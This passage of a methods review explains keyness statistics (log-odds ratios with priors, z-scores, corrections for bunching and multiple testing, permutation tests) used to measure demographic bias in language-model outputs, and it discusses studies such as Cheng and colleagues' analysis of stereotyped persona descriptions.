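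Adding this prior to both conditions gives 70 uses in 20,000 tokens for A and 610 in 110,000 for B. The rates are now 3.5 and 5.5 per 1,000, and the z-score is −3.66. The word appears strongly typical of B, although both conditions used it at the same rate. The prior makes up half of the smaller set but only a small part of the larger one, so it pulls A much further toward the background rate.

Kessler avoids this problem by scaling the prior to each condition's size. In the example, B would get 100,000 tokens of background text and 100 imaginary uses of "spelling". Both adjusted rates would be 3.5 per 1,000, and the z-score would be zero. Pooling the two conditions also avoids the problem, because the pooled rate of "spelling" would be 6 per 1,000.

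Studies in this area often compare sets of different sizes. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared each model's 90 descriptions of Asian women with its descriptions of all white people and of all men. They took their prior from the other texts in the dataset but did not report the prior's size, so a reader cannot tell whether it affected the comparison.

Kessler also warns about the common programming mistake of adding the imaginary uses of the word to the top of each fraction but leaving the rest of the prior out of the bottom. For most words, the error nearly cancels when the conditions are the same size, but not when the sizes differ.

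### Words that occur in only one condition

A large prior lowers the z-score, but a very small one can also hide real differences when a word is missing from one condition.

Suppose "spelling" occurs 60 times in condition A and never in B, and the pooled prior is worth only one token in total. The prior then adds 0.003 uses of "spelling" to each condition. The log-odds ratio is very large, at 9.9, but the variance includes 1/0.003, or about 333, so the z-score is only 0.54. The z-score was 3.11 for counts of 60 and 30, so a much larger difference is being treated as much weaker evidence. A pooled prior worth 2,000 tokens gives a much more reasonable z-score of 5.64 for 60 against 0.

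The problem is that the approximation behind the variance formula is poor when the adjusted count is close to zero. The documentation of a Python package for the method of Monroe and colleagues gives an example in which the word "very" occurs 1,000 times in one text and never in the other. With a prior of 0.05 for every word, its z-score is −2.21. Reducing the prior for "very" to 0.001 changes the score to −0.44. The score shrinks only because the smaller prior inflates the variance, though the documentation presents reducing the prior as a way to shrink the word's score.

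A researcher can guard against this by separately listing words that occur often in one condition and never in the other. These words may be the clearest evidence of different treatment, but a score with too small a prior can leave them out.

### A prior that removes most words

Even with a well-chosen Dirichlet prior, every word gets some score, and the researcher has to decide where to cut the list. Monroe and colleagues offer an alternative, the Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at no difference. This sets the difference for most words to exactly zero, leaving a nonzero value only where the evidence is strong enough. They then rank the remaining words by the log-odds ratio, without dividing by the standard error.

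On abortion, a few words dominated the result. The Republican words were "kill", "babi", "procedur", "child", "mother" and "abort", and the Democratic words were "women", "woman", "decis", "famili", "friend" and "right". Monroe and colleagues also applied the method to speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no party difference. Very few words had nonzero values, and those values were very small. "Football" was slightly Republican, and "great" and "women" were slightly Democratic.

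A similar check would be useful for model outputs. A researcher could run the method on two sets of texts generated from the same prompt, in which case it should list few or no words.

The Laplace prior requires much more computation because there is no simple formula for the scores. The researcher still has to choose how strict to be, by setting the prior's strength for the whole word list at once. A stronger prior leaves fewer words with nonzero scores.

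### How studies set the size of the prior

The size of the prior varies widely between studies, and some papers do not report it.

Monroe and colleagues used a prior of 500 words per party per day, roughly what each party said per day on an average topic. The prior had almost no effect on topics with much more speech and strong party differences, such as defense after the invasion of Iraq. On topics with very little speech, it largely determined the estimates, as they intended.

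Kessler describes their method differently, as using a prior equal to the average number of words in a document. That prior would be far smaller than 500 words a day over two years, so a researcher who used it would not be reproducing the Senate analysis. Kessler prefers a prior ten times the size of each set of texts. The last row of the table shows the "spelling" example with a pooled prior of that size, which gives a z-score of 0.96.

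*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* used the full word counts of its background text as the prior. The background combined the stories from all three types of prompt, which asked for a story, another story or a different story. If each type produced the same amount of text, the prior was three times the size of each set and would have roughly halved the z-scores. The reduction matters less here than in a study that applies a cutoff, because this one used the scores only to rank two-word and three-word phrases. A phrase that scores high even with so large a prior probably reflects a real difference.

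Tan and colleagues based their prior on the pooled counts of the two conditions but do not state its total size. If they used the full pooled counts, their cutoff of 1.96 was about as strict as a cutoff of 3.4 without a prior. If they scaled the prior down to a few hundred tokens, it had almost no effect. Because they used the same procedure throughout, this uncertainty affects the strength of the evidence for each word more than the words' ranking.

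The settings also differ between software packages. The examples for the Python package use a flat prior of 0.05 for each word, and users who want an informative prior have to supply one. *tidylo*, an R package, estimates the prior from the data by default and offers an uninformative prior as an option. Two researchers using different packages with these settings could get different word lists from the same texts, even if both write that they "followed Monroe and colleagues".

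### An example with inconsistent numbers

*Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* includes a complete worked example, which is unusually helpful and also shows how easily the calculation can go wrong. GPT-4o was prompted to list ten products for a person of a given race and gender, with two sentences of explanation for each. The study collected 15 responses for each of 15 groups, 225 in total.

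The study defines the prior for each word as the word's share of all tokens, so the priors add up to one token. Its example uses short invented lists in which "rice" occurs 14 times for Asian women and never for White men. The study calculates a log-odds ratio of 3.774 but then uses 3.422 to calculate the z-score, and gets 2.28.

The discrepancy seems to come from a step that adds 0.5 to every count. The first calculation leaves this step out and adds only the prior of 0.359. The variance calculation uses 0.5 instead of the prior for "rice", but keeps the prior in the terms for the other words. Adding 0.5 throughout would give a log-odds ratio of about 3.45, close to the second value.

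The totals are also inconsistent. The counts in the paper's table add up to 28 tokens for Asian women and 40 overall, but the calculation uses 25 and 39. With the correct totals and the prior applied consistently, the z-score is 2.03, so "rice" still narrowly passes the cutoff. The paper does not make clear which version produced its main results. For words that occur in only one group, adding 0.5 instead of a tiny prior could change whether they pass.

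In those results, the highest-scoring words were "body" for Black people (3.81), "traditional" for Middle Eastern people (3.45), "headphones" for White people (2.78) and "cream" for Asian people (2.78). For Middle Eastern people, "air" and "purifier" both scored 3.02, presumably because they came from the same product, so one recommendation appears in the list as two findings.

No word passed the cutoff for Latino people. The paper suggests that the model may lack distinctive associations for this group or that the group may be underrepresented in the training data. A simpler possibility is that the study had too little text to detect a difference, since each racial group had only 45 responses. A word that occurred 12 times in the Latino lists and 4 times in the White lists would have a z-score of about 1.9 without a prior, just below the cutoff. The empty list therefore does not show that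 the model made the same recommendations to both groups.

The results for gender are harder to use because the paper contradicts itself. In its table, women have no significant words and men have eight, including "electric", "shaver" and "coffee". In the text, men have no significant words and women have a list that includes "water", "headphones" and "smartwatch". That list is identical to the table's list for White people, so it was probably copied by mistake. The table is more likely to be right, but confirming this would require the original counts.

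### What to report

Most of these problems would be easy for a reader to find and correct if papers published the inputs to the calculation as well as the final list. Another researcher needs the following to reproduce a score:

- the rules for splitting the texts into words, including whether "baby" and "babies" count as one word;
- the total number of tokens in each condition and every word's count in each, including words that did not pass the cutoff;
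- the source of the background text, the total size of the prior, and whether that size is the same for both conditions;
- the treatment of words that are missing from one condition or from the background text;
- the variance formula, the cutoff and any minimum count;
- the software, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

The word list should give the counts and the log-odds ratio next to the z-score, because a z-score also depends on the amount of text. With ten times as much feedback at the same rates, the z-score of "spelling" without a prior would rise from 3.11 to 9.85. A complete entry could read: "spelling", 60 in 10,000 tokens against 30 in 10,000; log-odds ratio 0.57; z-score 2.86; pooled prior of 2,000 tokens. From that entry, a reader can recalculate the score with a different prior and see whether the word still passes.

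## Checking that the differences are more than chance

A z-score above 1.96 means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but only if the standard error is right. The standard error is usually too small when a word's occurrences are concentrated in a few texts. Even with a correct standard error, a researcher who tests thousands of words will find many that exceed 1.96 by chance. With enough text, differences too small to matter will exceed it too. Each of these problems needs its own remedy.

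### Words that bunch together in a few texts

The variance formula treats every token as an independent draw, but a word that has already appeared in a text is much more likely to appear again. For example, a comment that mentions spelling once will often mention it again.

In the earlier invented example, "spelling" occurs 60 times in condition A and 30 times in condition B, with 10,000 tokens in each. If each condition consists of 100 comments of 100 tokens, the z-score is 3.11 no matter how the occurrences are spread across the comments. The last column of the table instead treats each comment as a single observation. It divides the difference between the average rates by a standard error based on how much the rate varies from comment to comment.

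| How "spelling" is spread | Comments with the word in A | Comments with the word in B | z-score from word totals | Score from whole comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One use per comment | 60 | 30 | 3.11 | 4.45 |
| Ten uses per comment | 6 | 3 | 3.11 | 1.02 |

In the bottom row, the whole difference comes from nine comments, and a few more or fewer by chance could erase it. As a rule of thumb, if a word comes in clumps of *m*, the real standard error is about √*m* times the formula's. Here, dividing 3.11 by √10 gives 0.98. The formula can also be too cautious, as the top row shows. When no comment uses the word more than once, the totals vary less than independent draws would.

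*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares British fiction by men and by women. The name "Matilda" appears 577 times, at a rate of 56.7 per million words in the men's texts and 20.2 in the women's. A chi-square test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work) below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only 5 of the 409 texts, and one text by a man contains 408 of the uses. A t-test on the rate in each text gives a p-value of 0.44, so the difference is not good evidence that male authors generally use the name more.

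To find out how often this happens, Lijffijt and colleagues repeatedly divided the fiction texts at random into two sets of 200. Such sets differ only by chance, so about 5 percent of a word's p-values should fall below 0.05, 1 percent below 0.01, and so on. The chi-square test failed to produce this pattern for 57.6 percent of the 3,302 words tested, and a related test, the log-likelihood ratio, failed for 65 percent. Three tests that treat each text as one observation failed for only 3.6 to 4.8 percent, all of them infrequent words spread unevenly across the texts. When the researchers shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, the chi-square test no longer gave p-values that were too small for any word, which shows that the errors arise because words bunch within texts. The z-score without a strong prior is close to the square root of the chi-square value, so it has the same weakness.

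Bestgen (2014), in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, ran a similar experiment on collections of English texts from Australia, Britain, India, New Zealand and the United States. An earlier analysis of these collections had ranked "thalidomide" among the most typical words of British English, although all 55 uses came from one text. Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five collections 10,000 times and applied a cutoff so strict that only about ten shuffles should have produced any significant words, but all 10,000 did. The shuffles produced an average of 577 significant words each, and still averaged 170 after a check on dispersion, which is how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over the texts.

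An even stricter cutoff doesn't solve the problem. When Bestgen raised it enough to reduce false positives to the intended rate, only 31 of about 1,050 words in the real comparison still passed. "Center" and "color" no longer counted as typical of American English. The standard error is wrong by a different amount for each word, so a cutoff high enough to exclude "thalidomide" is much too high for "color".

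These collections contain long texts on many subjects. Words probably bunch less in short comments on the same essays, but few studies of model outputs report how much. Researchers can easily check by calculating the standard error from the rates in individual texts and comparing it with the one from the formula.

### Testing thousands of words at once

With a vocabulary of 4,000 words and no real differences, about 200 words will pass the 1.96 cutoff by chance, even if the standard errors are correct. If a comparison gives 260 significant words, most of them could be false positives, and the z-scores alone are not enough to tell which.

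The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 4,000 words, 0.05 becomes 0.0000125, which corresponds to a z-score of 4.37. The chance of even one false positive in the whole list is then at most 5 percent. The stricter cutoff also makes differences in infrequent words much harder to detect. A word that is three times as common in one condition needs about 17 uses in total to pass a cutoff of 1.96, but about 85 to pass 4.37.

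A less severe option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the words on the list. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

1. Sort the words by p-value, smallest first.
2. Give the word in position *k* a limit of 0.05 × *k*/4,000.
3. Find the last word whose p-value is within its limit, and keep it and every word above it.

If that word is in position 40, its limit is 0.0005, or a z-score of about 3.48. The list then has 40 words, of which about two are likely to be false positives. This is usually acceptable for a list that the researcher will interpret as a whole. For a claim that rests on one word, the Bonferroni correction is safer.

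The number of tests should include every comparison in the study. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) presents a case study of how three models respond to users with different Chilean names across nine kinds of task. Testing 4,000 words for each of the 27 combinations of model and task would mean 108,000 tests and about 5,400 false positives at the 1.96 cutoff. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing the measures before seeing the results, so that researchers do not report only the significant ones. Researchers should also choose the minimum count, the list of deleted words and the size of the prior in advance, since each can change which words turn out significant.

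Neither correction makes up for a wrong standard error. The 170 words that Bestgen found in an average shuffle all passed a Bonferroni-corrected cutoff.

### Large samples and small differences

If the word rates stay the same, quadrupling the number of texts quadruples every count and halves the standard error, so the z-score doubles. The table shows this, with no prior, for a word that occurs 4.2 times per 1,000 tokens in one condition and 4.0 times in the other.

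| Tokens per condition | Counts | Rate ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 420 and 400 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 400,000 | 1,680 and 1,600 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 1,600,000 | 6,720 and 6,400 | 1.05 | 2.81 |

The difference is one extra use in every 25 comments of 200 tokens each. A student would never notice it, but it is statistically significant in the largest sample.

*Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics* (Koplenig, 2019) makes the same point with percentages. According to the paper, a difference between 50.05 percent in one group and 50.00 percent in the other becomes highly significant at about 600,000 cases. The 50.05 is probably a mistake for 50.5, since a difference of 0.05 points would take tens of millions of cases. Either way, a significant result shows that a difference probably exists but gives little information about its size.

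A word list needs to show the size of each difference as well as its z-score. The rate ratio and the difference in uses per 1,000 tokens are the easiest measures of size to understand. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) suggests another measure that is well suited to separate texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from one condition uses the word at a higher rate than a randomly chosen text from the other. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

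Mildenberger's *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) recommends using significance to decide which words stay on the list and effect size to rank them. Evert's *Measuring Keyness* combines the two in one score, based on a confidence interval for the rate ratio (the range of ratios compatible with the data), widened to allow for the number of words tested. The score is the end of the interval closest to no difference, or zero if the interval includes no difference. With 4,000 words tested, counts of 60 and 30 in equally large conditions score zero, while counts of 600 and 300 support the claim that the word is at least about 1.5 times as common in the first condition. The interval still treats occurrences as independent, which is one reason to follow Evert's advice and count the texts that contain a word instead of its individual uses.

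### Tests that treat each text as one observation

The most direct remedy for bunching is to calculate the word's rate in each text and compare the two sets of rates. Sönning illustrates this with an invented word and ten 2,000-word texts per side. The counts are 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 10, 18, 20, 30 and 36 on one side, and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 10 on the other. The totals are 130 and 22, which would give a z-score of about 7.7 without a prior. A chi-square test on these totals gives a p-value below one in a quadrillion. With texts as the unit, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.025, and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the rank order of the rates, gives 0.022.

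The difference is probably real, but the sample size is 20 texts, not 40,000 words. If this word had been one of 4,000 tested, the difference would not have been significant after a Bonferroni correction. With ten texts per condition, an exact rank test can meet that corrected threshold only if every text in one condition uses the word at a higher rate than every text in the other.

Whether to compare averages or ranks depends on the kind of difference the researcher wants to find. Bestgen (2017) explains in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences* that comparing ranks is more sensitive to a small difference that runs through many texts, while comparing averages is more sensitive to a few texts with very high rates. If only one of the two tests is significant, Bestgen advises caution and a look at the word's distribution.

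Short model outputs often contain a word once or not at all, so it is simpler to compare the share of texts that contain it, known as the document frequency. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) uses this measure to find words that models favor when they produce their own versions of human texts. It adds one to the number of texts so that a word missing from one side can still be compared. In Sönning's example, the word occurs in 8 of 10 texts on one side and 5 of 10 on the other, and the p-value rises to 0.155 because the test does not account for how often each text uses the word. Longer texts are more likely to contain any given word, so the shares are hard to compare if one condition's texts are much longer.

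In a matched design, only inputs where the word appears in exactly one of the two responses are informative. Suppose "evidence" appears only in the White condition's comment for 50 essays and only in the Black condition's comment for 25. If the cue made no difference, the word would be equally likely to appear in either comment for each of these 75 essays. The split gives a z-score of about 2.9.

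Setting a minimum count for each word is useful alongside these tests because it removes words too rare to produce a convincing result, which also reduces the number of tests. The researcher should apply the minimum to both conditions combined, because requiring it in each condition would discard words that occur in only one. Requiring a word to appear in a minimum number of texts is better, because a name like "Matilda" can pass almost any minimum count if a few texts repeat it often.

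Bestgen's 2017 study shows the uses and limits of such a minimum. It tested which words were more frequent in British or American English in two collections of 500 texts each, then checked whether the differences went in the same direction in two much larger collections.

| Test | Significant words | Confirmed | Significant words found in at least 5% of texts | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 577 | 83% | 280 | 92% |
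| Wilcoxon | 122 | 99% | 113 | 100% |

One of the unconfirmed words was "male", which had 177 American uses and 89 British ones, with a chi-square p-value below 0.00000001. The minimum removed many such errors, but not all. Bestgen did not compare lists of equal length, so part of the Wilcoxon test's advantage probably comes from keeping fewer words.

### Shuffling the condition labels

A permutation test asks how large a difference would appear if the labels "Black" and "White" had nothing to do with the texts. It works with any score, including the z-score with a prior. The steps, adapted from Mildenberger, are:

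1. Calculate every word's z-score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among whole texts, keeping the number of texts in each condition the same.
3. Recalculate every z-score and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. For each word, count the shuffles whose score was at least as far from zero as the real one. Add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one.

A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the condition labels among whole texts and recalculates each word's score. The word's p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a score at least as large as the real one. A word concentrated in a few texts will score high in many shuffles, so its real score must be even higher to stand out. In Mildenberger's example, a conventional test of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades found about 40 percent of 193,170 words significant at the 5 percent level. When the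 labels were shuffled, the conventional test usually produced many more false positives than it should have, while the permutation test usually did not.

This procedure also prevents a large prior from making the test stricter than it appears, because the same prior shrinks both the real score and the shuffled scores it is compared with. Shuffling the labels does not change the pooled counts, so the researcher needs to calculate the prior only once.

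With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). Passing a Bonferroni cutoff for 4,000 words therefore takes at least 80,000 shuffles, and Mildenberger recommends millions for accuracy. To save time, a researcher can run a few thousand shuffles first and continue only with the words that have low p-values.

A check that takes less work tests the list as a whole by counting how many words pass the study's usual cutoff in each of about 1,000 shuffles. If the real list has 120 words and the shuffled lists average 30, roughly a quarter of the real list may be due to chance. The same reasoning gives 16 percent for Bestgen's comparison of 170 words with about 1,050.

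The shuffling has to follow the study's design. In a matched design, the researcher should swap labels only between responses to the same input, so that the shuffled conditions still contain the same essays. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) uses such a test to compare people's stances with a model's simulations of them. The test randomly flips the sign of the difference within each pair, assuming only that the two members of a pair are interchangeable if no real difference exists. For essay feedback, the difference would be the word's rate in one comment minus its rate in the other comment on the same essay. No word can pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 4,000 words with fewer than 18 essays, because there are too few combinations of signs.

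When names signal the group, the researcher should shuffle the group labels by name, so that each name's texts stay together. Twelve names can be split into two groups of six in only 924 ways, so a study with six names per group cannot get a p-value below about 0.002, even with 900 texts per group. Shuffling the texts separately would give much smaller p-values, but this would test for a difference between those particular names rather than between the groups.

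### Resampling the texts to get an interval

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of texts. The researcher draws texts at random from each condition, allowing the same text to come up more than once, until the new set is as large as the original, then calculates the rate ratio from the new sets. After several thousand repetitions, the range of the middle 95 percent of the ratios is an approximate 95 percent confidence interval. In a matched design, the researcher draws inputs instead of individual texts and keeps the responses to each input together.

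Lijffijt and colleagues used the bootstrap as a significance test by checking how often the resampled texts reversed the direction of the difference. The test performed well in their random splits, and better than the t-test or the Wilcoxon test for words with 20 to 50 occurrences. It was also more conservative for common words in their comparison of male and female authors. Under the chi-square test, men used "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more than women, which a reader could easily take for an interest in space and direction. None of these four differences was significant under the bootstrap test after a correction for multiple testing.

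Bestgen objects that the bootstrap test resamples each group separately, so it does not simulate the case where the groups are the same. A permutation test simulates this case by shuffling texts between the groups. It therefore seems best to use permutation for the p-value and the bootstrap for the confidence interval around the effect size.

### Splitting one condition and repeating the study

Another check, which needs no extra statistics, is to randomly split the texts from one condition into two halves and compare them using the whole analysis, with the same prior, minimum count and deleted words. Both halves come from the same prompt, so a sound procedure should find almost no distinguishing words. If it finds 80, there is little reason to trust a list of 100 from the real comparison. Repeating the split many times shows whether the first result was typical.

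Apart from the demographic difference, the two halves should differ in the same ways as the conditions do. In a matched design, every condition uses the same essays, so if the halves contain different essays, words from those essays will add to the differences between the halves and make the check too strict. Generating two responses to every essay and comparing the first responses with the second avoids this.

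Replication on new material is a harder test. For 4,000 words with no real differences, a z-score cutoff of 1.96 gives about 200 false positives on one task, but only about five words will pass on two independent tasks in the same direction. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the different question of which words in a piece of advice make an AI agent change its planned action. It calculates each word's z-score separately in a simulated science laboratory and in a set of web-browsing tasks, then ranks words by the smaller of the two scores, so a word that is distinctive in only one setting ranks lower. For example, "fails" scored 48.9 in one setting and 14.7 in the other, so it is ranked by 14.7.

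Replication helps only with errors that are independent. If both tasks use the same six names, a quirk of one name can affect both results. Tan and colleagues also repeated their analysis with different numbers of essays. This shows whether a word list is stable as the number of essays changes, but it is not an independent check because it reuses the same material.

### When no word is significant

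An empty list, like the one for Latino people in the product recommendation study, can mean that the model treats the groups alike or that the study was too small to find a difference. With a Bonferroni correction for 4,000 words, even a word that appears 60 times in one condition and 20 times in another of equal size just misses the cutoff, with a z-score of 4.25.

Confidence intervals can distinguish the two explanations. If the interval for a word's rate ratio runs from 0.95 to 1.06, any difference is small, but if it runs from 0.4 to 2.5, the study provides almost no information about that word. A researcher who wants to claim equal treatment should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the intervals for the relevant words exclude a difference that large.

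Small differences in many words can be significant together even when no single word's difference is. Suppose ten hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" each occur 52 times in one condition and 40 times in the other. Each has a z-score of about 1.2. Together they occur 520 and 400 times, which gives a z-score of about 3.9. This test is valid if the researcher chose the ten words beforehand, though it still needs a check on whole texts. Choosing the words because they were all more common in the same condition would guarantee a high score.

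### Should researchers test significance at all?

Corpus linguists have argued for years over whether these tests make sense for language. Koplenig describes an influential argument by Adam Kilgarriff that people never choose words at random, so the hypothesis of no difference is never true and a test on a large enough sample will always reject it. Stefan Gries replied that effect sizes solve much of the problem. Lijffijt and colleagues accept that words are not independent but conclude that the test should change. It is more credible to assume that texts are independent, and tests based on that assumption already exist.

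Koplenig rejects significance tests for a different reason. The tests require texts to be selected at random, even though the words in them need not be random, and no collection of texts is a random sample of a language. Most conversations go unrecorded, and nobody knows what proportion of English is spoken. In Koplenig's invented example, a highly significant result becomes nonsignificant under about half of the possible mixes of spoken and written sentences. Better statistics cannot correct for a biased sample. Koplenig would use statistical models only to describe the collection at hand, and would rely on replication in other collections for broader conclusions.

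Mildenberger is less concerned about sampling from an abstract population, such as all the texts an author could have written. Medical researchers also treat their patients as a sample representing future patients. Koplenig responds to such arguments that researchers must still explain why the process that produced the texts resembles random sampling, which they can rarely do for a corpus.

Others would keep the scores but stop treating them as tests. Bestgen's 2014 paper called this probably the most reasonable approach, with the chi-square value used only to find words worth a closer look. The 2017 paper abandons that position because it only hides the problem. "Thalidomide" still ranks near the top of the list, whether or not anyone converts its score into a p-value. Sönning agrees that most analysts want a useful ranking more than a hypothesis test, but finds that significance tests comparing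 the rates in separate texts also rank words better than those based on word totals. Across 100 separate samples of academic writing and fiction, the Wilcoxon test gave more consistent rankings than the log-likelihood ratio test, with reliability of 0.93 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, simple measures of how large a difference is, such as the rate ratio, ranked words better when calculated from word totals.

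Bestgen's later position is more convincing. Even a purely exploratory list should show how widely each word is spread across the texts. A claim that a model treats groups differently goes beyond exploration, so it also needs evidence that the differences would appear again.

### What changes when a model writes the texts

Koplenig's main objection is much weaker for generated text, because the population is well defined. It is all the texts that a particular model would produce from a particular set of prompts at a given temperature. Separate calls to the model are random draws from that population, provided that the conversations share no memory. Koplenig also notes that psychologists can draw causal conclusions from students who are not a random sample of humanity, because they assign the students to conditions at random. The same reasoning applies to generated text, because the experimenter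 decides which cue goes with which request.

Words within a generated text are not independent of one another. A model that mentions spelling in a comment will tend to mention it again, as a teacher would. This repetition makes word counts vary more than they would if words were independent, so the ordinary z-score overstates the evidence. Stock phrases can have the opposite effect. If nearly every comment contains "great job" exactly once, the count varies less than it would under independence, and the z-score understates the evidence. Tests that use whole texts as the unit of analysis handle both cases.

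The model's answers also vary with the wording of the prompt, the essay and the name, as well as at random. A thousand responses to one prompt can show very precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but not how it responds to other wordings, essays or names. To draw conclusions about essays in general, the researcher has to treat the essays, rather than the responses, as the sample. Even then, the result extends only to essays like those in the study and to the version of the model that was tested.

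Kilgarriff's objection, by contrast, becomes stronger. Almost any change to a prompt shifts the probabilities of the next words at least slightly, so the hypothesis of exactly no difference is probably false for nearly every word. A researcher who keeps generating text, which is easy to do, will eventually find thousands of words with statistically significant differences. It is therefore useful to compare a racial label with an irrelevant cue, such as a sentence saying that the student sits by the window. If the irrelevant cue changes word rates as much as the label does, the label's effect may only reflect the model's sensitivity to an extra sentence.

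Because generating text is easy, a researcher can keep adding batches, test the results after each one, and stop as soon as a word shows a significant difference. This produces false positives much more often than 5 percent of the time, so the researcher should fix the number of texts before the first test. If the results suggest something unexpected, the researcher can generate a fresh set of texts and use it to test only the words involved. Analysts of existing texts, such as Senate speeches or Victorian novels, can almost never get a fresh set to test.

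## Results for descriptions of people, with explicit group labels

In the study that brought the z-score to language models, Cheng and colleagues combined five racial or ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three gender labels (man, woman and nonbinary person). "Latine" is a gender-neutral form of "Latino". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 90 descriptions for each of the 15 groups, or 2,700 in total.

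### The words for each group

The table shows some of the words that distinguished each group in GPT-4's descriptions, leaving out pronouns and the labels themselves.

| Group | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles, hazel, rosy |
| Black | strength, strong, community, powerful, curly, resilience, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, silky, delicate, heritage |
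| Middle Eastern | olive, headscarf, traditional, religious, culture, flowing |
| Latine | vibrant, heritage, family, music, proud, passionate, dancing |
| Man | beard, jawline, muscular, tall, sports, jeans |
| Woman | delicate, petite, beauty, grace, curves, modest, jewelry |
| Nonbinary | identity, norms, expectations, androgynous, express, pronouns |

The White list is almost entirely about coloring, while the other racial lists mix appearance with culture, character and ancestry. The nonbinary list is almost entirely about gender. GPT-3.5's lists for White people and men also include everyday words such as "good", "friendly" and "casually".

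Each gender list pools five racial groups, so a word used heavily for one group can appear on the list. For example, "hijab" distinguished women as a whole, presumably because of the descriptions of Middle Eastern women.

Cheng and colleagues identified words specific to a combination of race and gender by keeping only those that distinguished the group from both White people and men. They published lists for eight of the 15 groups, covering women and nonbinary people who are not White. GPT-4's list for Black women included "strength", "resilience", "braids" and "crown". Its list for Latina women included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm".

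They also counted how many descriptions contained "resilient" or "resilience". The words were concentrated in descriptions of Black women and, to a lesser extent, other women of color. In many other groups, fewer than 10 percent of descriptions used either word.

### Checking the lists with other methods

Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the group from word frequencies, using 80 percent of the descriptions. On the remaining 20 percent, average accuracy was 0.96 for GPT-4's descriptions and 0.92 for GPT-3.5's.

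These figures are less impressive than they seem, because a classifier can score highly without telling the groups apart. Each classifier decides whether a description belongs to one group or to any of the others, so with 15 equally large groups, always answering "another group" is right 93 percent of the time. If the averages cover all the classifiers for race, gender and their combinations, this strategy would average about 87 percent. GPT-4's result is well above that, but GPT-3.5's is only modestly better.

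The second check was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of word frequencies are from their average. Each word contributes part of the total, so words can be ranked by contribution. The top words from both checks overlapped substantially with the z-score lists.

The overlap makes it unlikely that the lists depend on one formula. However, all three methods used the same descriptions, so their agreement cannot show whether other prompts would produce similar words. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their six prompts and found no significant differences in the top words.

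### Comparison with human writers

An earlier study asked White and Black Americans to describe themselves, and also to imagine being the other race and describe themselves that way. The descriptions by people imagining they were Black contained the most stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same prompt and applied their stereotype lexicon to the human and model texts. The models used words from the lexicon at a higher rate than the human writers did.

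This result is weaker evidence than the lists of distinguishing words, because the same lexicon gave misleading results for GPT-3.5. The human texts also contained a wider range of stereotypes than the models' texts, where the stereotypes were positive. A text with a higher rate of words such as "tall" is not necessarily more harmful than one with fewer but nastier words.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) reports a similar contrast for personas, fictional users that help designers plan a product. Participants found ten AI-generated personas more positive and more stereotypical than ten written by experts in human-computer interaction. They also found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative, so a stereotyped description can still seem well written.

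### How flattering words can stereotype

The descriptions were strongly positive. On a scale from −1 to +1, an automatic sentiment score averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. The distinguishing words averaged only 0.05, and none scored below zero. Most were neutral words, such as "petite" or "heritage", that appeared in flattering descriptions. The positive tone was a default, since the models could write negatively when the prompt asked for someone "that you dislike".

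Cheng and colleagues argue that these texts can still stereotype, for several reasons:

- **They reduce people to their group.** "Culture" and "heritage" distinguish most of the non-White groups, so ancestry becomes the main fact about the person. White people get freckles and, in GPT-3.5's case, the word "good".
- **They repeat familiar tropes.** "Petite" and "delicate" recall the portrayal of Asian women in Western media as submissive and exotic. "Vibrant" and "curvaceous" recall the sexualized portrayal of Latina women.
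- **They can make hardship seem normal.** Praising Black women for resilience treats adversity as something they should be able to endure. Research on people links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health.
- **They can draw attention to the stereotype they contradict.** GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women. Readers usually assume that a writer mentions something because it is worth mentioning, so the word can imply that independence is unusual in a woman.

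The last argument makes it hard for a model to do well, because a description of a woman could count as stereotyped whether or not it mentions independence. Looking at the whole set of descriptions solves this, because "independent" would not distinguish women if the model used it equally often for men.

The evidence of harm is also indirect. Cheng and colleagues' word counts support the claim that the models portray groups differently and repetitively, but the study did not test how readers respond to the generated texts. The claim that these portrayals hurt people is plausible, but it depends on the health research, which concerns expectations that people live with in other settings.

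Models describe some groups in unflattering terms. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) used the same analysis to compare portrayals of dialect speakers and speakers of standard German. In a task about carelessness, Qwen 2.5 7B associated words such as "struggles" (z-score 3.43) and "errors" (2.33) with dialect speakers, and "diligent" (3.53) with standard speakers. The topic invites some criticism, but both groups had the same topic.

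### Does the prompt ask for stereotypes?

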